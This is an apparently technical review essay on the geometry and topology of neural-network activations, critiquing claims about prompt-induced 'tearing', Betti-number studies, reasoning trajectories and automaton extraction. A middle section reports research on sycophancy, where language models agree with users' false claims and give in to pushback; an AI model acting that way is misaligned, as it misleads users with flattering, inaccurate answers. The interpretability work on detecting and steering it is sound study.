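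The reported values for parity, 0.58 and −0.24, are less extreme and not symmetric around zero. The first and third steps can explain this. Each baseline activation is xᵢ = m + zᵢ, where m is the average and zᵢ is what distinguishes number i from the rest. Suppose a prompt shrinks every zᵢ by the same factor. This is plausible near the output, where answering "odd" or "even" no longer requires the exact number. Subtracting the baseline then leaves a negative multiple of zᵢ. Removing the part along xᵢ adds back a little of m for every number, because xᵢ contains m. All the uᵢ therefore share a component, although the prompt didn't move the numbers in a common direction.

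Let t be the share of xᵢ's squared length that belongs to zᵢ, and suppose the zᵢ are orthogonal to m and to one another. Shrinkage alone then gives uᵢ · uⱼ = t for every pair. If a class offset, orthogonal to everything else, accounts for a share δ of the squared length before the final rescaling, the three measures become

same class: uᵢ · uⱼ = t(1 − δ) + δ

different classes: uᵢ · uⱼ = t(1 − δ) − δ

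all pairs: x̂ᵢ · uⱼ = √(t(1 − t)(1 − δ))

The first two reported values determine t and δ, so the third equation makes a prediction:

| Prompt | δ | t | Predicted x̂ᵢ · uⱼ | Reported, average of both kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Parity | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Primality | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Social pressure | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

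This model is crude. For example, t describes the baseline, so it should be about the same in every row. But uniform shrinkage and one linear feature still reproduce the main pattern, including the positive values that Zhang and colleagues interpret as evidence of a mechanism that protects the network from "semantic collapse".

They attribute the weaker divergence for primality to primes being sparse and hard to separate along one direction. Unequal class sizes would have a similar effect. Only 46 of the numbers from 1 to 200 are prime, so after centring, the primes' offset is 77% of the difference between the two class offsets, and the other numbers' offset is 23%. This smaller offset is easily lost among changes specific to each number.

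### A linear law that holds for any vectors

Zhang and colleagues also derive an equation that they describe as proof of a "profound linear coupling" between the original similarity of two numbers, S = x̂ᵢ · x̂ⱼ, and the similarity of their changes:

uᵢ · uⱼ = λS + k, with λ = pᵢpⱼ / (qᵢqⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the component of vᵢ along x̂ᵢ, qᵢ is the length of the rest of vᵢ, and k contains all the other terms. Because λ and k differ from pair to pair, the equation is an identity that would hold for random vectors too. Each point on a scatter plot lies on some line, but the line can differ from point to point.

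The correlations in the data, between 0.41 and 0.84, are a real finding. But they don't require a special mechanism either, because uniform shrinkage puts all pairs on a single rising line:

uᵢ · uⱼ = ((1 − t)S + 2t − 1) / t

The claim of tearing has a more basic problem, which is that the experiment uses 200 separate numbers with no continuous path of inputs between them. Any one-to-one map between two finite sets of points is a homeomorphism, so a claim about topology needs a rule for which points count as connected. Zhang and colleagues did not compute any topological quantity.

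### What the ablation removes

Zhang and colleagues tested causation by subtracting the class-specific vector for "odd" or "even" from the activation during a run. Accuracy on parity fell from 100% to 38.57%. They conclude that the deformation is necessary for classification.

Accuracy starts at 100% because the test uses only numbers that the model had already classified correctly. A linear account also predicts the fall, because after this point the network only normalises the activation and takes inner products with the vectors for the output words. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that linear predictors can achieve no lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. (This doesn't determine their accuracy.) Removing the difference between class averages just before a linear readout should therefore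 ruin the answer, whether or not earlier layers bent the space.

The subtraction doesn't necessarily make the two averages equal. If the class-specific vector is the average vᵢ for the class, subtracting it returns each average to its baseline value plus a shift common to both. Any baseline difference between odd and even numbers remains, and could favour the wrong answers. That might explain the accuracy below 50%, which Zhang and colleagues instead attribute to the similarity of neighbouring numbers. The result may also be partly chance. They give no sample size, but 38.57% would match 27 correct answers out of 70, and with 70 answers, random guessing would land at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time.

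They did not run the usual control of subtracting a random vector of the same length. Their second version of the ablation removes only the part of the class vector orthogonal to the activation. It gave almost the same results as the first version, with a similarity above 0.98, so it adds little as a check.

### How much bending do prompts need?

A prompt's effect is nonlinear if no affine map can reproduce it. The test is to fit an affine map on some inputs and check how well it predicts the activations for others. Testing on the same 200 numbers used for the fit would not be informative, because in a space with thousands of dimensions an affine map can usually send 200 points to any 200 targets.

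Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran this kind of test. They gave the same texts or images to three language models and three models that also process images, each time with two different prompts. For example, one prompt asked about the topic of a story and the other about its emotion. They then fitted five increasingly flexible maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second:

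| Map | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Translation | one shift for all inputs |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | rotation, reflection and a change of overall size |
| Axis-scaled map | a separate stretch along each rotated axis |
| Affine map | arbitrary linear mixing of dimensions |
| Nonlinear map | bending, by a small neural network |

On held-out inputs, translation explained the largest share of the change. Allowing affine maps added the second-largest share, and allowing nonlinear maps added little more. But a translation preserves all distances, and a rigid map with uniform scaling preserves their order from smallest to largest, so neither can bring inputs with the same answer closer together relative to the others. Affine maps were the simplest maps that nearly recovered the arrangement produced by the second prompt.

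Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the activation at one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. Translation alone moved many outputs towards the second prompt's task, and each more flexible map improved them further. The nonlinear map recovered the arrangement best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis scaling. Their nonlinear map had only one hidden layer, so a more powerful one might explain more. On this evidence, prompts do change relative distances, as Zhang and colleagues say, but an affine map accounts for most of the change.

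Some of the distortion comes from the way we write numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, placed numbers in ordinary sentences and compared their activations in six models. The difference between two numbers' logarithms predicted the distance between their activations better when a constant was added for every pair on opposite sides of 10. Adding a constant also helped at 100, and the effect there was 4 to 13 times as large. It did not help at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, or at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures.

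A linear feature would produce a constant boost. If all numbers from 10 up carry an extra vector d, orthogonal to everything else, every squared distance across the boundary grows by |d|². In five of the six models, in most of the layers analysed, a constant boost fitted better than one that grew with the original distance.

A boundary in the geometry is also weak evidence of what a model can do with it. Only Gemma and Qwen placed a boundary at or near 10 when Cacioli asked them to classify the numbers. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli added the direction for "ten or more" while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62 logits, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the boundary was much clearer, the change was only 0.018. Likewise, the layer where Zhang and colleagues found the greatest divergence may not be the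 one that most affects the answer.

Training can also stretch a space in ways that no single affine map describes. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) reports that learning to classify expands the regions around the boundaries. Brandon and colleagues later saw the same expansion in their networks for AND, OR and XOR. Both results concern the map from continuous inputs to activations, whereas Zhang and colleagues study the map between activations under two prompts.

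Context can rearrange a model's representations as well as stretch them. *ICLR* (2025) gave a language model sequences of words that traced random walks on a graph, giving familiar words new neighbours. With enough context, the words' activations suddenly rearranged to match the graph. For the days of the week, the new structure appeared without displacing the old one. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that an explicit rule is more powerful than examples, and can determine whether a concept's representations form a cycle or a branching tree. Because only a cycle contains a loop, this is closer to a topological change than anything in the parity experiment.

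*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* found that the way context moves some concepts in one model predicts, better than chance, how it moves other concepts in another model.

Zhang and colleagues' results still show that a parity prompt moves odd and even numbers differently. The class-specific changes for numbers written as digits and as words had a similarity of 0.82, so they don't depend only on spelling. They also develop mostly in the middle and later layers. We can't tell from the data whether the prompt creates the separation or amplifies one that is already there, like the period-2 component of GPT-J's number code. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a probe could read parity from the baseline activations.

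### Does social pressure entangle the classes?

Under the social-pressure prompt, the similarity within classes (0.35) was almost the same as between them (0.32). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model failed to separate odd from even, and that this "manifold entanglement" explains sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

A model that answers "even" for every number doesn't need to separate the classes in its last layer, so the missing separation may only reflect the model giving the same answer each time. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model agreed with the professor, so it is unclear whether this explanation applies. They also suggest that the prompt has little to do with mathematics and that the model "has no intention of separating mathematical concepts here". If so, the result is a weak test of whether the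 model fails to separate them.

The wording also put mild pressure on the model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told seven models that the user believed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement hardly changed when the user claimed to be an expert, but fell when the prompt said "They believe" instead of "I believe".

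If sycophancy came from a general failure to tell true claims from false ones, agreement with a true claim should be hard to distinguish from agreement with a false one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simple facts and sums that the models knew, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07, and linear directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Adding the sycophantic direction increased agreement with false claims and left agreement with true ones largely unchanged.

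From layer 30 onwards, the two directions became somewhat more similar again. A measurement at the end of the network, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' table, could therefore miss a distinction present in earlier layers. Their layer-by-layer curves also showed no negative similarity under social pressure, but a small class offset can exist without making the similarity negative. In the model with shrinkage, the similarity stays non-negative whenever δ is less than t(1 − δ).

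Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how models respond when a user doubts a correct answer. A linear probe on Gemma-3-4B was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The two kinds of reply also differ in wording, which the probe may have detected, so the steering experiment is better evidence. Steering a small set of attention heads raised accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%, while steering them in random directions left it at 42.7%.

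Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied how a user's stated opinion changes a model's answer. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user named a wrong option. They copied the last token's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. In a control with no opinion, they swapped the letters of two options so that a different letter was correct. Copying the activation then had almost no effect on the answer before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases which one it retrieves.

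A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. When Chen and colleagues switched these heads off, most of the sycophancy disappeared, while accuracy on questions without an opinion barely changed. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Pushback that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer. In these experiments, sycophancy comes from an added signal, and the model can answer correctly again once that signal is removed, without any extra separation between the classes.

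## Does topology explain how networks separate classes?

Topology studies the properties of a shape that every homeomorphism preserves, such as the number of pieces and holes, and ignores distances and angles. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, several groups have measured these properties in small classifiers. Some conclude that networks separate classes by simplifying the classes' topology.

Topological studies of networks mostly use Betti numbers. The number β₀ counts separate pieces, β₁ counts independent loops that can't shrink to a point within the shape, and β₂ counts enclosed voids. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a flat ring has (1, 1, 0), and the surface of a ball has (1, 0, 1). The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), because one loop runs around the hole and another around the tube.

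### Estimating holes from points

A data set is a finite number of points, so strictly speaking every point is a separate piece and there are no holes. Persistent homology gives the points a shape by joining any two that are at most r apart and filling in every triangle whose corners are all joined. It then records how the Betti numbers change as r grows. For twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the result is:

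| Joining distance r | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.52 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.52 to 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| above 1.73 | 1 | 0 |

When r reaches 1.73, triangles that join every fourth point cover the centre and fill the loop. Because the loop persists over a wide range of r, an analyst would treat it as a real feature and dismiss short-lived ones as noise.

This method still depends on distances. If one of the twelve points is missing, the other eleven could come from an open arc, which has no loop. But persistent homology finds a loop between r = 1 and r = 1.73, because the ends of the arc are close together.

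### A disc inside a ring

Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) gives the best-known example of a topological obstacle to classification. One class is a disc of radius 1/3, and the other is a ring around it with inner radius 2/3 and outer radius 1. No straight line separates them, because any half-plane that contains part of the disc extends to infinity and so includes part of the ring.

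A layer with two tanh units computes tanh(Wx + b). If the matrix W is invertible, this is a homeomorphism from the plane to a square, so the ring still surrounds the disc after any number of such layers. If W isn't invertible, it flattens the plane onto a line or a point, which mixes the classes. Olah's network with two hidden units reached 80% accuracy on this task. That may not reflect any progress, since always answering "ring" would score 83% if the points were spread evenly over both shapes.

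One more dimension is enough to separate the classes. We can raise each point (x, y) to the height x² + y² and then separate them with a horizontal plane. We can also fold the plane into one quarter by replacing x and y with |x| and |y|. A third method adds the outputs of three ReLUs, each measuring how far a point lies in one of three directions 120 degrees apart.

| Method | Quantity compared with a threshold | Highest value on the disc | Lowest value on the ring | Does the ring keep its hole? |
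|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | x² + y² | 0.11 | 0.44 | yes |
| Folding | \|x\| + \|y\| | 0.47 | 0.67 | no |
| Three ReLUs | sum of the three outputs | 0.33 | 0.58 | yes |

The three ReLUs bend the plane into something like the corner of a box, with the disc near the corner and the ring further out, so a flat plane can separate them. The ring keeps its hole, which it loses only in the folding method. A network can therefore make two classes linearly separable without simplifying the topology of either.

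### What the impossibility result assumes

It is tempting to think that the obstacle applies only to smooth activation functions such as tanh. Pandey (2023), in *Topological understanding of Neural Networks*, says that a network with ReLUs can separate the disc from the ring because the ReLU isn't smooth. With only two units per layer, however, it can't. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proves a general limit that holds at any depth under these conditions:

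- The input has at least two dimensions, and no hidden layer is wider than the input.
- Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.
- The activation function is uniformly continuous, and continuous one-to-one functions can approximate it uniformly.

The ReLU meets the last condition because we can replace its flat half with a curve that rises very slightly. If a two-unit ReLU network separated the disc from the ring, it would still separate them after a small enough change of this kind and a slight adjustment to any singular weight matrices. But the altered network would be a homeomorphism followed by a flat boundary, which can't separate them. Folding avoids this limit by using more units, four to fold both coordinates, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

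The obstacle also arises only if the ring is unbroken and the network must classify every point correctly. Johnson points out that any function on a discrete set of points extends to one that satisfies the theorem's constraint. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a narrow network from classifying a finite sample correctly, since the boundary can pass through a gap between the sampled points.

Neural ODEs, which move points along a continuous flow instead of through separate layers, face the same obstacle in the plane. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) removes it by giving every point extra coordinates that start at zero, so the flow can lift one class past the other. The extra coordinates also lowered losses on images. The paper suggests that they make the flow smoother, which could explain the lower losses even if no class of images surrounded another.

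### Counting holes layer by layer

The largest experiment on this question is by Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*. They built three data sets whose classes have known Betti numbers:

| First class | Betti numbers | Second class | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine discs | (9, 0) | a larger disc with nine holes, which surrounds them | (1, 9) |
| nine solid rings | (9, 9, 0) | nine solid rings, each linked with one of the first | (9, 9, 0) |
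| nine hollow spheres | (9, 0, 9) | a larger sphere around each and a ball inside each | (18, 0, 9) |

Naitzat and colleagues compared networks using tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor (here 0.2) instead of replacing them with zero. The networks had four to ten layers, and they trained at least 30 of each design until these made no errors on the training data and almost none on new points. To estimate the Betti numbers, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between points by the number of links. They chose settings that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input and used the same settings for every layer.

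The estimated Betti numbers fell through the layers with all three activation functions, fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. In one narrow ReLU network trained to detect five discs in a square, the number of pieces was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 from layer 2 to layer 8. The loops in the linked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the reduction happened in the last few layers.

Four real data sets showed a similar pattern: handwritten digits, radio signals from stars, banknotes and faults in electric motors. Here the correct scale was unknown, so Naitzat and colleagues had to examine several. For images of the digit 0, the sum of the Betti numbers was:

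| Scale | Activation | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| 1.5 | leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | leaky ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
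| 3.5 | leaky ReLU or ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a scale of 1.5, the network seems to simplify a very complicated shape, but at 3.5 the shape is already simple before the network processes it.

### Did the topology change?

Naitzat and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that ReLU can change topology, while tanh can do so only through rounding errors. (In single precision, for example, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1.) But leaky ReLU, like tanh, is one-to-one and continuous, with a continuous inverse. A leaky ReLU layer with ten inputs and ten outputs is therefore a homeomorphism unless its weight matrix is singular, which is very unlikely after ordinary training. In the digit experiment, layers 1 to 9 were all ten units wide, yet the leaky ReLU count at scale 1.5 fell from 340 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 8. The underlying topology almost certainly didn't change between those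 layers, so the network must have moved points closer together relative to the scale of measurement.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, examined the same question without measuring distances between activations. A ReLU network applies one affine map within each polytope of its input space, so a computer can check whether points in two different polytopes have exactly the same activation. The method treats such points as one point and calculates the Betti numbers of the resulting space. Beshkov first reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers that Naitzat and colleagues had found in the three artificial data sets, but with the new method the numbers fell much more gradually. The new method also has errors, because it checks only polytopes that contain data and may match a data point with a point that could never occur. But its result is consistent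 with the argument from leaky ReLU that much of the early fall was geometric.

In another of Beshkov's experiments, networks classified points on four nested spheres with alternating labels. In the network whose layers Beshkov plotted, points from different polytopes overlapped only in the last layer.

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, dispute that topological complexity declines steadily from layer to layer. They trained 100 ReLU networks on nine discs and the region around them, and another ten on handwritten digits. Their measure of complexity didn't fall at every layer, and it tended to rise as training improved accuracy. However, this measure gives more weight to holes that persist over a wider range of scales, so it can rise when a network enlarges an existing hole. Naitzat and colleagues counted holes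 at a fixed scale, so the two studies disagree less directly than they seem to.

### Linked rings that stay whole

If two classes form linked rings in three dimensions, the rings can't be separated unless one breaks or passes through the other. In four dimensions, we can shift one ring by one unit along the fourth axis. This keeps every distance within each ring the same, and the hyperplane halfway between the rings separates the classes.

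Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, trained a network to find a solution of this kind. It had four layers of 20 tanh units, and the training loss included a penalty for changing distances within a class:

loss = classification loss + β × mean of (distance in input − distance in output)²

Here β is the weight of the penalty, not a Betti number, and the mean includes only pairs from the same class. The network separated the rings and almost perfectly preserved the distances within each. This is a counterexample to the idea that networks must break or simplify tangled classes to separate them.

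Beshkov and colleagues don't show what networks do without the penalty. They report that ordinary training destroyed the rings' topology, but their evidence is a two-dimensional projection and a decrease in distances within each ring. A loop that is intact in 20 dimensions can look broken in a projection, and shrinking a ring doesn't remove its hole.

Preserving distances also lowered accuracy on handwritten digits, from 97.0% without the penalty to 95.9% at β = 1 and 88.2% at β = 10. The penalty did make networks more robust to small changes designed to mislead them.

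### Cause, consequence and spare dimensions

Even a real fall in Betti numbers might be a consequence of successful classification. Under neural collapse, each class shrinks towards a single point, which has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) whatever the class's original shape. A linear classifier doesn't need the classes to collapse, and other classifiers may not need them to move at all. For example, a classifier that labels each point by its nearest neighbours could separate the disc from the ring in the original plane.

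Topology is often no obstacle to computing logical functions. The difficulty with XOR comes from affine geometry, because no straight line separates its two classes on the four corners of a square. A homeomorphism of the plane can move the corners to any four distinct points, including positions where a line does separate the classes, and a network with two tanh hidden units can compute XOR. Separating the disc from the ring requires three hidden units.

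Parity faces a topological obstacle if the numbers lie along a line, because a homeomorphism of a line can only preserve or reverse their order. Adding a second dimension removes this obstacle. Olah notes that 2n + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any n-dimensional manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces). By that count, the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream would be enough for manifolds of up to 6,143 dimensions. Johnson's theorem doesn't cover transformers, because they add each layer's output to its input and their feedforward layers are usually wider than the residual stream.

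Olah, who later co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, returned to the 2014 essay in an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025). After a decade of trying to understand networks through topology, Olah wrote, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". Olah had found the linear representation hypothesis and the study of circuits (networks of connected features) more useful, but added that linear representations needn't conflict with the view that data lie on manifolds.

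### What to measure in a language model

To make a topological claim about a language model, one first has to specify which points form the shape. *TIPS* (2026) uses the activations for all the tokens of one question at one layer, so the loops it finds are in the arrangement of a single text's activations. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses the final-token activations for 250 prompts of one kind, which is closer to the shape of a class. Because these shapes are built from different points, a result about one is only weak evidence about the other.

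Comparing layers requires matching their features, because two layers can each have one loop but not the same one. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Gardinazzi and colleagues that uses zigzag persistence to follow features from layer to layer.

The inputs also need meaningful intermediate cases. Days of the week are a good candidate, since phrases such as "very early on Monday" can fill the gaps between them. Seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1 would produce a loop that lasts from r = 0.87 to r = 1.95.

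Even with such inputs, a layer can't split a connected set of activations, because it is a continuous map. It can join separate pieces, so it is more realistic to look for layers that glue activations together by mapping different ones to the same point. A researcher could take a continuous path between two activations, run the later layers on closely spaced points along it, and look for distant points that end up at the same activation. To show that this gluing matters for the model's answer, the researcher would also need to intervene, for example by keeping those points apart and checking whether the model can still classify them.

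## What geometry appears when a model reasons in several steps?

A deduction is a sequence of statements, so a model that reads or writes one produces a sequence of activations. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this sequence as a path and ask whether deductions with the same logical form follow similar paths when their subject matter differs.

### Position, velocity and curvature

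Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps, and then restate each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One skeleton contains the steps "A → B", "A" and "B". In its weather version, converging moisture leads to thunderclouds. In its finance version, a firm with enough income can meet its interest payments. Language models read these texts, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each step t to get one vector, y_t. This vector is the position, and two further quantities describe the path:

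velocity = y_{t+1} − y_t

curvature = 2 sin θ / |y_{t+1} − y_{t−1}|

Here θ is the angle between one velocity and the next. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. For example, the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees and its ends are √2 apart, so its curvature is about 1.41.

The table gives average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, before and after randomly reordering the steps. The similarities are cosines for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature.

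| Texts that share | Position | Velocity | Curvature | Position, shuffled | Velocity, shuffled | Curvature, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logical skeleton | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Position depends mostly on language, while velocity and curvature are most similar for texts with the same logical structure. Five other models showed the same pattern without shuffling. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of the path.

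### Logic or template?

Taking differences removes whatever stays constant through a text, which is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose each position is the sum of a constant part of length 3, for topic and language, and a part of length 1 for the step, and that different parts are orthogonal. Two texts with the same constant part but different steps then have a position similarity of 0.9 and a velocity similarity of 0. Two texts with different constant parts but the same steps have a position similarity of 0.1 and a velocity similarity of 1. These values don't depend on what the step parts represent.

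They could represent wording, because all versions of a skeleton have their "if ... then" sentences in the same places, and their conclusions cite earlier steps by number. The sixth step of the weather text begins "From [1] and [5]" in English and "Aus [1] und [5]" in German, and the finance text cites the same two numbers. Another skeleton would have different citations in different places.

Shuffling doesn't separate these explanations, because it moves the "if" sentences and the citations along with the logic. It does show that the similarity isn't just an effect of a step's position in the text, since shuffled steps fill the same positions. A stronger test would break the logic but keep the template, for example by swapping the premise "A" with the conclusion "B". This turns a valid inference into a fallacy but leaves the "if" sentence and the citation in place. If the velocities still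 matched after this swap, they would reflect the template.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) also objects that the analysis concentrates on idealised logical structures rather than the noisy text models usually process. Taking differences can also discard useful information. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) examines differences between successive layers instead of successive sentences. On a set of science questions, a linear probe on a single activation picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a classifier that used the differences. But the differences contained much less information about wording (an R² of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for the activation).

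When a model writes its own reasoning, the length of the text also affects the path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured directness, which is the distance between a path's ends divided by its total length. If n equal steps go in unrelated directions, directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.03 for 1,000. Models write more on harder problems, so the paths for those problems looked less direct. Correcting for length reversed this relation. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for comparable models without that training. On problems about whether a logical formula can be true, the two groups hardly differed, at 0.26 and 0.24.

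### Capacity during a chain of thought

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) studies which intermediate results later steps can read, which a path's shape doesn't show. It uses manifold capacity, which measures how many classes a linear readout can separate per dimension. The activations for one class form its manifold. Two manifolds projected onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions eventually become inseparable. This happens at roughly N* dimensions, and the capacity is 2/N*.

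To calculate N*, Chun and colleagues reverse the sign of every activation in the "false" class. They then take the cone of all weighted sums of the resulting vectors, with non-negative weights. N* is the average squared length of a random vector's projection onto this cone, where each coordinate of the vector is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

If 256 activations all point the same way after the sign change, the cone is a single ray, N* is ½ and the capacity is 4. If they are all orthogonal to each other, each contributes ½, so N* is 128 and the capacity is about 0.016. A hyperplane can separate the classes in both cases, but capacity is higher when the difference between the classes is large relative to the other variation among the activations.

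The task was to evaluate nested expressions such as "(True or False) and (False xor True)". Each operation is a node in a tree, and the largest trees had 31 nodes. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning got 99.2% of final answers right on these when it wrote out every node's result, but 59% when it had to answer immediately. At layer 20, a node's capacity peaked just before the model wrote its result and then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, less sharply, when the model needed the result for the next operation up the tree. Linear probes could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two nodes.

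Chun and colleagues found similar pulses in two other models and in a task where Ministral had to decide from a written description whether an applicant met a set of criteria. They interpret the pulses as a way to save space in the residual stream by making a result easy to separate only while the model needs it.

The first peak has a simpler explanation, since a model about to write "True" or "False" has to separate the two anyway. The second peak is better evidence of computation. It remained when the model was prompted to write asterisks instead of the values it was combining, although those values were still in the text from earlier steps. The model also used nearly the same two directions for the left and right inputs at different nodes, which suggests that it applies one procedure repeatedly.

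Later layers may still be able to use a result after its capacity falls. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes, stretching the space far enough along the probe's direction brings the capacity close to 4. This stretch is an affine map, so it doesn't change what a linear probe can decode. Showing that the fall frees space for the next operation would require keeping the capacity high and checking whether that operation gets worse.

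### Merging states until they form an automaton

A recurrent network updates a single activation with each input. Its state can be discrete if many input sequences lead to the same activation. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained such networks on streaming parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. In this task, the network reads zeros and ones, and after each input it outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, needs only two states for this task, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

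Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten digits. They treated each distinct activation as a state and recorded which state each input led to. At first, the states grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every sequence, so the network had memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every input led back to an existing state, and the network suddenly worked on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 digits.

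Merging happens because outputs vary continuously with activations. If two sequences require the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other's activation closer also improves its output. For two nearby activations, van Rossem and Saxe derive the final distance between them:

distance² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs for the two sequences differ after the same further inputs. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of such continuations in the training data and with how strongly the outputs depend on the activation. If B is zero, the formula gives A when A is positive and zero when A is negative. Two states therefore merge only if their correct outputs match after any further inputs, and only with enough data and small enough initial weights. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiments met the first condition.

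Some equivalent states never merged, so the final automaton had more than two states. A standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to the two-state machine. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) had already reported that automata extracted from recurrent networks tend to shrink when training continues after the network has learned its task.

Here, merging distinct points, which no homeomorphism can do, explains how a continuous network follows a discrete rule. This explanation may not carry over to language models. In a small transformer trained on subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention patterns but no clear merging in the activations. They also cite evidence that transformers don't generalise parity to inputs of arbitrary length.

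### Beliefs in a simplex

The inputs determine the state exactly in streaming parity, but often a predictor can only infer it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The best possible predictor keeps a belief η, which is a list of probabilities for the states, and updates it after each token x:

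η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Row i, column j of the matrix T(x) gives the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x.

One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". Before any input, each has probability 1/3. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3), so 1 comes next, or a random digit that happened to be 0 (probability 1/6), so 0 comes next. Dividing by the total gives these two states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the next token is 1, it must have been the fixed 1, so a random digit is certain to follow.

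With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle (a simplex), and each corner represents certainty about one state. For another three-state process, the beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal by fitting an affine map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which activation, the fitted points collapsed to the centre.

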